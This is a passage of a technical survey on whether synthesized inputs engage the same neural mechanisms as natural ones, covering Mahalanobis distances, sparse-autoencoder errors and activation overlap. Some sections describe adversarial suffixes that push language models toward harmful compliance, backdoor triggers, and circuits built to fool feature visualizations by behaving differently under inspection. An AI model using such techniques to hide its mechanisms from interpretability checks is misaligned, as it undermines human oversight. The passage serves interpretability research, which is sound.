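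*Shrinkage*, a milder remedy, mixes the estimated covariance with a simple matrix, such as one with the average variance in every diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. This raises the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate and affect the distance most. In the toy example, giving the simple matrix 10% of the weight lowers A's distance from 10.2 to 4.20 and B's from 4.25 to 3.39.

A third option is to estimate variances only along the leading principal components. Liu and Chen use the first 200, then add the squared length of the residual, the part outside those components, divided by the smallest variance they kept. In the toy example, keeping two of the three components puts B above A because the one left out is h3. This is luck, since components are chosen by variance alone. Keeping only one component also discards the difference between h1 and h2, and B drops below N. So two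 researchers could rank A and B in opposite orders using the same activations and scores with the same name.

### Distances without a normal distribution

A single mean and covariance describe a cloud of points shaped like a stretched ball. But natural activations may form several clusters or lie along a curved surface, and the mean may then fall in a region that no natural input reaches. A *nearest-neighbour distance* measures how far an activation is from the closest one in the reference set, without assuming a shape. But it depends on how densely the reference set covers each region, so it tends to give high scores to rare natural inputs. It also weights all directions equally unless the researcher rescales them first.

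The *local-PCA residual* that Grant and colleagues use assumes that natural activations lie near a smooth surface. For each reference activation x, the method finds its nearest neighbours and computes the principal components that explain at least 95% of the variance among them. These directions define a flat patch that approximates the surface around x. With P as the projection onto the patch, the score of a new activation v is

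min over x of ‖(I − P)(v − x)‖

where I is the identity matrix. The score is the distance from v to the closest patch, extended indefinitely in its own directions. Liu and Chen base each patch on 30 neighbours. The extension creates a blind spot, because an activation can lie far beyond all natural ones and still score near zero if it continues in a natural direction. An optimizer that exaggerates an ordinary feature might produce just that.

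Neither score fixes the problem in the toy example. With 1,000 natural inputs as a reference set, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.1 away from N, 0.5 from B and 0.85 from A, so this distance ranks them in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance does. If the local patches contain the directions of h1 and h2 but not h3, the local-PCA residual is close to zero for B and large for A. In Liu and Chen's tests with pathways planted in language models, neither the nearest-neighbour distance nor the local-PCA residual had an average AUROC above 0.62 on any task.

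### Why norms mislead in transformers

In most transformers, attention heads and MLPs do not read the residual stream directly. It first passes through a normalization layer, which in many recent models is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h)_j = g_j · h_j / √((h1² + … + hD²) / D)

Here g_j is a fixed, learned weight for dimension j. Doubling every component of h doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the components but removes scale in the same way. An optimizer therefore has to change the residual stream's direction, not just its size, to raise an MLP neuron's activation.

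Scale still matters somewhat, because later heads and MLPs add their outputs to the unnormalized stream. If the stream's norm doubles and those outputs stay the same, each output changes the stream's direction only about half as much. An unusual norm at one layer can therefore affect the computation in later layers by altering the stream's direction there.

A more serious problem is that some tokens have enormous norms even on ordinary text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few values in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, the largest value was 2,622 and the median magnitude was 0.2. A vector of 4,096 numbers of magnitude 0.2 has a norm of about 13, so this one value makes its token's norm about 200 times larger.

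These massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and at predictable tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they appear only at the first token of a text. In LLaMA2-7B they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B at words such as "and" and "of" as well. They emerge abruptly in an early layer (the second in LLaMA2-7B) and stay nearly constant until close to the final layer.

Sun and colleagues also showed that the models depend on these values. Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their average values had practically no effect. A massive activation therefore works like a built-in constant and carries little information about the text. At a token where the model normally has one, a small norm would be more anomalous than a large one.

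Massive activations also distort the normalized state. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they inflate the denominator in the normalization layer, which gives the affected tokens drastically different representations. Removing scale therefore does not make these tokens comparable with others.

Tokens with massive activations distort the Mahalanobis distance whether or not the reference set includes them. Suppose one token in a hundred has a value of 2,500 in some dimension and the others are close to zero. The standard deviation in that dimension is then about 250, so every token with a massive activation lies ten standard deviations from the mean, although all of them are normal. An ordinary token whose value jumps from almost zero to 200 is less than one standard deviation away, although that jump is abnormal. Leaving the tokens with massive activations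 out of the reference set makes the jump detectable, but it also puts those tokens much further from the mean in standard deviations.

The best solution is probably to compare first tokens with first tokens and full stops with full stops. The formatting of the prompt also matters. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a case in which the first punctuation mark lost its massive activation when the input began with a special beginning-of-text token. If a researcher adds that token to the natural texts but not to the synthesized prompt, the norms may differ for this reason alone.

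A synthesized prompt could also create a massive activation at a token that would not normally have one. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these activations to a single dimension in the input of one MLP. If that dimension's value is extreme enough, the MLP's output contains a massive activation. An optimizer that happened to push the value past this threshold would make the activation norm jump suddenly. The jump would be worth knowing about because attention tends to concentrate on such tokens, but it would not show how the prompt activates its target.

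### Removing the norm from the distance

Variation in activation norms also affects Mahalanobis distances in image classifiers. The usual version fits a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance, then takes the squared distance to the nearest class mean. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many of these networks, the activation norms of natural images varied much more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. Images with small norms received small distances whether or not they resembled the training data. Plain black or single-colour images, for example, often produce weak activations, so they were mistaken for in-distribution images.

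Their remedy is to divide every activation vector by its norm before estimating the means and the covariance, and to do the same to each new vector. With the threshold set so that 95% of natural images passed, this reduced the average share of foreign images that also passed from 42.5% to 34.9% across 44 classifiers. Only three models did not improve, and two of these already had well-behaved norms. Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the data. It let through 41.8% of foreign images, or 38.9% when combined with the division by the norm.

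The improvement was greatest for simple artificial images. Müller and Hein used 17 kinds, such as random noise, and counted a kind as a failure if more than 10% of its images passed as normal. On three of the networks, the original distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds, and the new one failed on none. These test images are the most like synthesized inputs, but they weren't optimized to activate anything. Gradient ascent would more likely produce large activations than small ones, so the improvement may not carry over to synthesized inputs.

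Mahalanobis++ divides each activation vector by its norm before computing the distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this removes the score's dependence on the norm. RMSNorm also divides by the norm, apart from a constant factor and the weights g_j. Neither changes the Mahalanobis distance if the weights are non-zero and the covariance is re-estimated after the scaling. In a transformer with RMSNorm, Mahalanobis++ on the residual stream is therefore the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the vector that the next head or MLP receives. This makes it a more sensible choice than the unnormalized distance, but it does not show which parts of that vector the next component uses.

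### Which anomalies register at which layer

Whether an anomaly is detectable can depend on which layer is measured. Li, Zhu and colleagues studied the 12-layer language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They fitted a normal distribution to each layer's activations on ordinary English sentences and scored new sentences by summing the negative log-likelihoods of their tokens. They then compared pairs of sentences that differed in a single anomaly, usually one word.

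In RoBERTa, the kind of anomaly affected whether the score rose and at which layer. Grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating" generally raised it from layer 3 or 4 onwards. Violations of meaning, such as cats that "bake" their food, mostly raised it only from layer 9. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as prosecutors accusing sheriffs instead of defendants, did not raise it at any layer. BERT and XLNet were less sensitive, and only grammatical errors clearly raised their scores. In the lower layers of all three models, the score also correlated strongly with how rare a token was. A synthesized prompt full of rare word fragments would therefore probably have a high distance in those layers, however the network processed it.

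An input can have a normal distance even when the model has information that it is anomalous. On the set with the prosecutors, the distance-based score at RoBERTa's best layer picked out the implausible sentence in 49% of pairs, no better than chance. But when predicting the critical word with that word hidden, RoBERTa assigned a higher probability to the plausible word in 94% of pairs.

Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models use separate mechanisms to detect different kinds of anomaly. Their results are compatible with this but only weakly support it. They measured only where the activations became unusual and did not alter any component to find out what caused the prediction. One of their sets of semantic anomalies also produced unusual activations in the early layers, so grammar versus meaning may not be the right division.

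### Combining distance with effect size

Distance cannot separate harmless from pernicious divergence, so one might also measure whether the unusual state affects the output. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a rule for this. Reward models are networks that score a chatbot's answers by how well people are likely to receive them. The rule applies to activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its activation from another run. Here the two runs usually process a better and a worse answer to the same question.

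The library estimates a mean and covariance for each component from unpatched runs. It flags any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, then measures how much the patch changes the model's score. If the change is less than 10% of the original difference in score between the two answers, the library labels the divergence harmless, and otherwise pernicious. It reports the share of components without pernicious divergence as a reliability score, and warns the user if this is below 0.7.

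Nadaf did not test whether these thresholds produce correct labels. The experiments compare other methods in the library. The distance threshold looks far too low for these models. Each component's output has 4,096 dimensions, so if the library applies the formula as written, typical natural activations have a distance of around 64 and the rule would flag nearly all of them. The label would then depend only on the effect size. A threshold based on the distances of held-out natural activations would be easier to defend.

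Better thresholds would not solve the underlying problem, as the toy example shows. Suppose a researcher replaces the state of N with that of B. B's distance of 4.25 exceeds the threshold, but the output remains 2, so the divergence counts as harmless under the rule even though the output now comes from the gap unit. If the researcher instead replaces a state of (0, 0, 0) with that of N, the output rises from 0 to 2. N's distance of 2.05 is just above the threshold, so N counts as pernicious even though it is a natural state with a natural mechanism.

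A small effect is also weaker evidence of harmlessness than the rule implies. Grant and colleagues' definition of the null-space requires the output to stay the same for every state in the chosen set, but the rule uses only one pair of answers. They also warn that a divergence may invalidate a claim about the network's intermediate layers even if it is harmless to a claim about its output.

The rule would be even less informative for synthesized inputs, because an optimizer selects them for their large effect on a target. If effect size means the effect on that target, nearly every synthesized input with an unusual state would count as pernicious, including those that use the natural mechanism.

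## What does the reconstruction error of a sparse dictionary tell us?

An alternative to measuring distances is to use a *sparse dictionary*, which rebuilds each activation vector from a few learned directions, called atoms. Because the dictionary learns its atoms from natural inputs, it may not fully rebuild a vector that a synthesized input produces. The part it leaves out is the *reconstruction error*. This error is an unreliable sign that the network's mechanism has changed, because it can be high for unrelated reasons and zero when the mechanism has changed.

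### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually obtain a dictionary by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that tries to reproduce its input. The input is an activation vector h with D components, taken from the model under study. In the general form given by Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder first computes m numbers, where m is much larger than D:

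z = σ(W · (h − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The numbers z1 to zm are the activations of the dictionary's latents. A decoder then adds up the atoms d1 to dm, each multiplied by the activation of its latent:

ĥ = b + z1·d1 + … + zm·dm

With more atoms than dimensions, copying h would be easy if every latent could be active. One way to prevent this is an *L1 penalty*. In that case σ is ReLU, and training minimizes

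loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (z1 + … + zm)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active, but it also shrinks the active ones. Suppose h − b points exactly along one atom of length 1, with strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the latent even though it uses the right atom.

A *top-k* SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents, not their size. Some shrinkage can remain. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 language models, Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions had norms about 10% lower than the originals.

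### Scores based on a dictionary

The simplest score is the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Dividing it by ‖h‖² gives the *relative squared error*, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than a vector of zeros.

The division can hide large failures. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, a massive activation can be about 200 times larger than the norm of all the other values in its vector. A dictionary that rebuilt only the massive value would lose everything else, yet its relative squared error would be about 1/200², or 0.000025. The informal research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes a related problem in the middle layers of language models. In larger models, the activations varied more, which made the reconstructions look better, but the models performed worse with them.

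To get another score by measuring that performance, a researcher replaces h with ĥ while the model runs and records the rise in cross-entropy. Researchers often report this rise relative to the one caused by removing the activation altogether, which can make a large increase look small. If the cross-entropy is 2.5 nats normally, 3.0 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with the activation removed, the reconstruction recovers 95% of the loss, yet the model's perplexity has risen from 12 to 20. For a synthesized input, it makes more sense to record how much the substitution changes the activation or output that the optimizer was trying to raise, provided this target lies in a later layer.

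The effect of a substitution depends on the direction of the error as well as its size. Gurnee, cited by Engels and colleagues, found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. Later studies found no such gap when the comparison changes were in the direction of the difference between two natural activations.

A researcher can also count the active latents, although this is of little use for a top-k SAE, where the count is normally k for every input. Another option is to count the latents that are active on the synthesized input but on nothing in the reference set. As with the toy network's gap unit, a latent may seem new only because the reference set is too small. With thousands of latents, some natural texts outside the reference set will also activate latents that seem new, so the right baseline is the same count on held-out natural texts.

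### Dictionary scores for the toy example

Suppose the toy network's dictionary has one atom, along (1, 1, 0), and both constants are zero. To keep the example small, we also allow the latent to be negative; a real SAE would need a second atom in the opposite direction. This dictionary leaves only 5.5% of the natural variance unexplained. The table gives the three inputs' scores under this dictionary, then under one with an additional atom along (−1, 1, 0).

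| Dictionary | Score | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One atom | Squared error | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| One atom | Relative squared error | 0 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| One atom | Change in output after substitution | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Two atoms | Squared error | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Two atoms | Relative squared error | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Two atoms | Change in output after substitution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one atom, B has the highest error, whereas the Mahalanobis distance ranked A first. The order changes because the error measures the length of the missing part and ignores how much natural inputs vary in that direction. The missing part has length 1 for A and 1.34 for B. If A's h3 were 2 instead of 1, its squared error would be 4 and A would rank first again, although its relative error would be only 0.33.

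Whether A looks unusual also depends on the choice between absolute and relative error. Its squared error is about nine times the natural average of 0.11, but about 40% of natural inputs have a higher relative error, often because their states are close to zero, which makes the divisor small.

Substitution with the one-atom dictionary gives the best result. Replacing A's state with its reconstruction removes h3, which nothing downstream uses, so the output stays at 2. B's reconstruction is (0, 0, 0), which turns off the gap unit, so the output falls to 0. Unlike the distances, this score is unaffected by the harmless divergence, but it is affected by ordinary reconstruction errors. For example, the natural state (1, 0.6, 0) is reconstructed as (0.8, 0.8, 0), which lowers the output from 1 to 0.8 even though the h1 unit produces it in both cases.

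Improving a dictionary can remove the evidence of an unusual mechanism. The second atom improves this dictionary by the usual standard, reducing the unexplained variance from 5.5% to 0.5%. The dictionary now reconstructs B perfectly, and only A has any error. B therefore has the same scores as N, although its output still comes entirely from the gap unit.

The latents still show that B is unusual. The second latent has an activation of 1.34 on B, while its standard deviation on natural inputs is 0.32. Comparing each latent's activation with its natural range would detect this, but counting active latents would not, since N and B each activate just one. If the second latent had a threshold of 1.06, it would fire exactly when the gap unit does, and most reference sets of 1,000 inputs would not activate it. But SAE training sets thresholds to improve reconstruction, so we have no reason to expect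 them to match the thresholds of the units that take the layer as input.

### Causes of a high error

A direction may be missing from the dictionary because it was rare in the SAE's training data. Engels and colleagues cite research by Templeton and colleagues, who found that how often a feature occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. A synthesized prompt about an obscure topic could therefore have a high error even if the model processes it just as it processes natural texts on that topic. The error on those texts is a useful comparison. If the error falls when a larger dictionary is trained on more data, it probably came from missing directions.

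The error may also be high simply because the activation vector is long. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derives a bound for autoencoders with ReLU units. As long as the same units remain active, the autoencoder is a linear function plus a constant, ĥ = Γh + β, and so

‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖β‖

where I is the identity matrix. For large activations, the bound grows in proportion to the norm.

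Dividing the reconstruction error by the norm of the activation made a large difference in Zhou's experiments. Zhou used ordinary autoencoders, which have fewer latents than input dimensions, to reconstruct the late-layer activations of an image classifier. Off-distribution images tended to produce smaller activations and so had smaller errors. For cropped images from two other collections, the raw error had AUROCs of only 0.37 and 0.08, and dividing by the norm raised them to 0.99 and 0.98. Synthesized inputs are more likely to produce large activations, so the norm alone could make their raw error high.

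Third, the dictionary may be poor even on natural inputs. Engels and colleagues studied about 247,000 activations from natural text in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For most dictionaries, a linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in squared error. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Some natural tokens are therefore consistently hard to reconstruct, and a synthesized prompt may have a high error only because it contains such tokens.

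Part of the error seems to persist however large the dictionary is. Engels and colleagues split the error vector into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the average number of active latents stayed the same. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error did worse than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were less interpretable. Missing atoms therefore probably account for less of the nonlinear error than of the predictable part.

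Two details of the paper matter for choosing a reference set. In the first few layers, the token's identity predicted the error better than the activation did, so prompts full of unusual word fragments should be compared with natural texts that contain the same fragments. The paper also excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because earlier research had found them easier to reconstruct. A 12-token synthesized prompt lies entirely within that range, so its error could look normal beside errors from the middle of long documents even if it is high for tokens so close to the start.

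Training may also produce the wrong atoms. Zhang, Wang and Wang presented a theoretical analysis at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in which standard SAEs generally fail to recover a model's true features unless those features are extremely sparse. A low error on natural inputs does not rule this out. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Their reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but SAEs with different random starts kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. Two dictionaries with equally low errors can therefore have different atoms, and the latents that a synthesized input activates for the first time might differ between them.

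### When a low error is misleading

Zhou argues that reconstruction error is a valid measure of novelty only under two conditions. The decoder must be able to reconstruct natural inputs from their latents, which a poor dictionary cannot do, and the new input's latents must lie within the range that natural inputs produce. Outside that range, a novel input can still have a small error. For example, an autoencoder without bias terms reconstructs an all-black image perfectly, even if its training data contained no black images, because every value stays at zero.

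In the toy example, B breaks the second condition under the two-atom dictionary because its second latent is far outside its natural range. The state (20, 20, 0) breaks it too. It is ten times the state of N and has a Mahalanobis distance of 20.5, but even the one-atom dictionary reconstructs it without error. An optimizer that targets a latent may well produce such states, because it tends to push the activation vector further along a direction the dictionary already contains. The SAE may also reconstruct an odd vector by activating many more latents than usual. A top-k SAE cannot do this, but with other types the number of active latents is worth checking alongside the error.

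An anomaly can also combine familiar directions in an unfamiliar way. If the toy dictionary had separate atoms for positive h1, negative h1, positive h2 and negative h2, it would reconstruct B from "negative h1" and "positive h2". Each of these latents would be active on half of all natural inputs, and both would be active together on about 7%, so only their strengths in B would be unusual.

Zhou addresses this by scoring the latents as well as the error. The method estimates the probability that the latents are normal and multiplies it by a probability based on the normalized error. An input with abnormal latents therefore gets a low normality score even if the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. The method would flag B under the two-atom dictionary, but it would also flag any other unusual strength, whether or not the mechanism had changed.

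### Detecting foreign images from their latents

Two studies from 2026 used SAEs to detect images from outside the training distribution of classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Both studies discarded the reconstruction and compared latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained top-k SAEs on several layers of two classifiers, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network ResNet-50. For each layer, they averaged the latents of the training images in each class. They scored a new image by the cosine similarity between its latents and the average for its predicted class, averaged over the layers. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and does not depend on their lengths.

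Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, applied a top-k SAE to the vector that ViT-B/16 uses to summarize the whole image. The SAE has 7,680 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. They selected the 15% of latents with the highest average activation in the predicted class and rescaled the activations to add up to 1. With p for the new image and q for the class average, the score is

Σ p_j · log(p_j / q_j)

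For example, suppose the class average over three latents is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the new image has (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The score is −0.16 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.17. Doubling all of the image's activations doesn't change the score, because it depends only on the relative strengths of the latents.

The table compares the average AUROCs of the latent-based scores with those of three distances computed directly from the activations. The two studies used different collections of foreign images, so the AUROCs are comparable only within each row.

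| Study and network | Latents | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmacharya and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Karmacharya and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.896 | 0.740 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Oh and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.841 |

On ResNet-50, the strongest competitor was ViM, which combines logits with the part of the activation outside the main natural directions. It reached 0.893, so the latents' advantage was very small. On ViT-B/16, the advantage came mostly from images that look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, for example, the latents reached an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.938 for Mahalanobis distance. On the two collections most similar to ImageNet, the latents did no better than relative Mahalanobis distance.

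Some of the improvement may also come from using several layers. Karmacharya and colleagues found that adding earlier layers improved nearest-neighbour distance more than it improved their own score, although nearest-neighbour distance still performed worse overall.

Oh and colleagues emphasize the share of foreign images that pass as natural, the measure Müller and Hein used. With their SAE score, 41.0% passed, compared with 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis distance. But in their supplementary results, Mahalanobis++, a simple change to an older distance, did at least as well as the SAE. It had the higher AUROC on four of the five collections, and an average of 39.5% of foreign images passed.

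The best way to compare latents also differed between the studies. Cosine similarity did best in Karmacharya and colleagues' study but worst in Oh and colleagues', where its AUROC was 0.814. A comparison chosen on one layer therefore may not work for scoring synthesized inputs on another.

Oh and colleagues also found that foreign images often activate the main latents of the class the network assigns them to, but less strongly than genuine members do. For example, images of plants and animals that the network misclassified as plant pots activated the main plant-pot latents. These anomalies reuse known directions, which suggests why comparing latent strengths might work when reconstruction error does not. Neither study tested reconstruction error directly, and neither used synthesized inputs.

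Karmacharya and colleagues also did not establish a difference in mechanism. They had a language model label the latents and judge whether the labels of the active ones fit the image. The labels fit foreign images less well, especially in later layers. The researchers caution that this pattern does not show where the cause lies, because a mismatch in a late layer may result from an earlier difference.

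### Optimized suffixes and known concepts

Unreadable prompts can also move a language model's internal state along familiar directions. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary from 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. They had language models write matching stories about the two concepts in each pair, then took the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories as the pair's direction. Unlike an SAE, this method does not try to rebuild the whole activation, so it has no reconstruction error.

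The next experiment added optimized suffixes, like those from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, to harmful requests and compared the model's state just before its answer with and without the suffix. In all three models tested, safety-related directions were among those along which the state shifted most, and the shift was towards the harmful side of the pair. Pushing the state back along these directions reduced the attacks' success more than pushing it in random directions did, so the directions have some causal influence on the answer.

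An SAE with atoms for these concepts might reconstruct much of the shift, leaving little of it in the reconstruction error. But we cannot tell from the shift how the suffix caused it. Any prompt that makes a model comply with a harmful request, whether a persuasive sentence or a string of noise, might move the state in a similar way. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading along one direction can come from a correlated concept and should not be taken to identify a mechanism.

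## Do synthesized inputs activate the same units as natural ones?

*Activation overlap* compares two inputs unit by unit, whereas distances and reconstruction errors compare a whole activation vector with a summary of natural ones. Researchers can therefore use overlap to compare a synthesized input directly with natural inputs that have the same effect. Low overlap suggests that the network processes them differently. But overlap is indirect evidence about mechanism, because a unit can be active without contributing to the effect.

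### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure treats each unit as either active or inactive. If one input activates the set of units S and another activates the set T, then

overlap = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The overlap between two inputs is the number of units active on both divided by the number active on at least one (the Jaccard index). If the first input activates units 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the second activates units 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) uses a different formula, which for two inputs is twice the number of shared units divided by the sum of the two counts. That formula gives 4/7, or 0.57, for the same example, so overlaps from different studies may not be comparable.

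A *rank correlation* avoids having to decide when a unit counts as active. It replaces each activation by its rank within the layer and correlates the ranks. Without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Suppose five units have activations (0.1, 2, 0.5, 3, 1) on one input and (0.3, 10, 0.2, 8, 1) on the other. The ranks are (1, 4, 2, 5, 3) and (2, 5, 1, 4, 3), which gives ρ = 0.8. Multiplying all the activations by ten would change nothing, so a large norm alone cannot lower the score.

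Both measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. If each input activated a random fraction p of the units, two inputs would have an overlap of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.11 for p = 0.2 and 0.33 for p = 0.5. Random activity would give a rank correlation of about zero, but some units in real networks respond strongly to almost every input, so even unrelated inputs tend to produce correlated activations.

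Natural inputs supply two yardsticks. The similarity between natural inputs of the same kind, such as two photographs of cats, indicates how high the score should be if the network processes a synthesized cat normally. The similarity between unrelated natural inputs, such as a cat and an aeroplane, indicates how much of the score has nothing to do with cats. A researcher can use both to rescale a raw similarity s:

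normalized similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

A value of 1 means the synthesized input is as similar to natural inputs of its kind as they are to one another, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than unrelated inputs are.

The conclusion can depend on the baseline. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies backdoors, which are planted triggers that change a language model's behaviour. It compares the attention heads associated with a trigger for a particular language with the heads for that language in ordinary use. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.43. These values seem low in absolute terms but are higher than the near-zero overlap obtained by shuffling the heads. The heads for a French trigger also overlapped with those for ordinary German, so some of the overlap comes from heads used for several languages.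 A comparison with shuffled heads cannot reveal this.

Overlap succeeds in the toy network, where the distances failed. N and A both activate the h1 unit and leave the gap unit silent, so their overlap is 1. B activates only the gap unit, so its overlap with N is 0. This success depends on the network having no units other than the two that determine the output.

### Class visualizations in an image classifier

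In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) used both yardsticks to test class visualizations, which are images synthesized to maximize the activation of the unit for one class in a classifier's last layer. The network was Inception-V1, an older classifier trained on ImageNet. They made ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen classes and compared them with natural images that the network classified correctly. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two natural images of the same class, for natural images of different classes, and for a visualization and a natural image of its class.

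The normalized similarity of the visualizations was close to zero throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, a cat photograph was about as similar to a visualization of a cat as to a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same result.

The rise towards the end is not surprising, because the optimizer selected the images for their effect on the last layer. The differences in the first layers are not worrying either, since a useful visualization might have unusual colours or edges. The middle layers matter more, because earlier research had described some of their units as responding to parts of objects. A visualization that explains how the network recognizes cats ought to activate the same ones as cat photographs do.

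Two features of the measurement may exaggerate the difference. First, a convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, and the correlation treats every position as a separate unit. A visualization with the right features in unusual places would therefore score low, although differences in position also lower the scores of natural pairs. Second, when the two yardsticks are close together, a small change in the raw similarity causes a large change in the normalized similarity. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the yardsticks differed by less than 0.01.

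To check whether any unfamiliar image would fail the test, they also recalculated the yardsticks with two other collections of photographs, ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which has none of them. Except in the last few layers, same-class pairs from these collections were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to natural images. They concluded that an ordinary change of data could not explain the failure. But both images in each new pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, so they shared whatever made that collection unusual. A stricter control would compare ImageNet-V2 images with ImageNet images of the same class.

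Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualization. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass the check, yet it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

It is less clear that passing is necessary. Most bird photographs activate units that respond to branches and leaves, but a synthesized image of a bird alone would not. Its activations could therefore correlate poorly with those of the photographs even if the network recognized the bird in the usual way.

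### Separating visualizations from natural behaviour

By modifying trained networks in two ways, Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to how a unit behaves on natural images.

Their *fooling circuit* consists of six units. Let F be an existing unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for visualizations. With a large constant k, the other three units in effect compute

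B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

On a natural image, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For example, if k is 100 and a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 1, then A is 8. On a visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. When a researcher tries to visualize A, the gradient therefore flows only through D, and the optimizer produces an image of a doughnut. E must recognize visualizations at every stage of the search, including the initial noise, so its training data included images from intermediate steps. It classified new images with 99.49% accuracy. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

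The second method uses *silent units*. Geirhos and colleagues added these units to a layer of ResNet-50 and gave them biases so negative that no natural image in the training set could activate them. Visualizations usually produce much higher activations than natural images do, so the search for a visualization eventually activates the silent units, which then determine the result. All 512 units in the layer had almost the same visualization after this change, but the network's accuracy stayed the same, and its predictions on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO were identical to those of the original network. Testing a network on unfamiliar photographs may therefore fail to reveal a pathway that only synthesized inputs activate.

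This is possible because a function's minimum and maximum do not determine its values in between. For example, take two functions on the interval from 0 to 1. One stays at 0 until the midpoint and then rises steadily to 1. The other rises steadily to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at the left end and a maximum of 1 at the right end, but at the midpoint one equals 0 and the other equals 1. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for broad classes of functions, including neural networks, where the inputs with the highest and lowest activation do not determine the activations in between. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often ordinary training produces units with misleading visualizations.

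### Human and machine-generated prompts

Kervadec and colleagues ran a comparable test on OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small language models from 2022. For each type of fact the models had to complete, the researchers compared three types of prompt: phrases written by people, strings from AutoPrompt, and "continuous" prompts, each a series of five optimized vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings. They kept only prompts that led the model to the correct answer more than 10% of the time.

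An MLP neuron counted as active for a prompt if its value was positive for more than 20% of the subjects inserted into the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100, pairs of prompts about the same type of fact had average overlaps in active neurons between 33 and 66, and pairs about different types had overlaps between 13 and 26. A simple linear classifier could also distinguish the types using the neurons of any single layer.

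The study gives a baseline overlap for similar prompts but not for unrelated ones, such as human prompts about different types of fact, so we can't tell whether an overlap of 13 to 26 is higher than the overlap between unrelated natural prompts. We would expect the same range if each prompt activated between 23% and 41% of the neurons at random.

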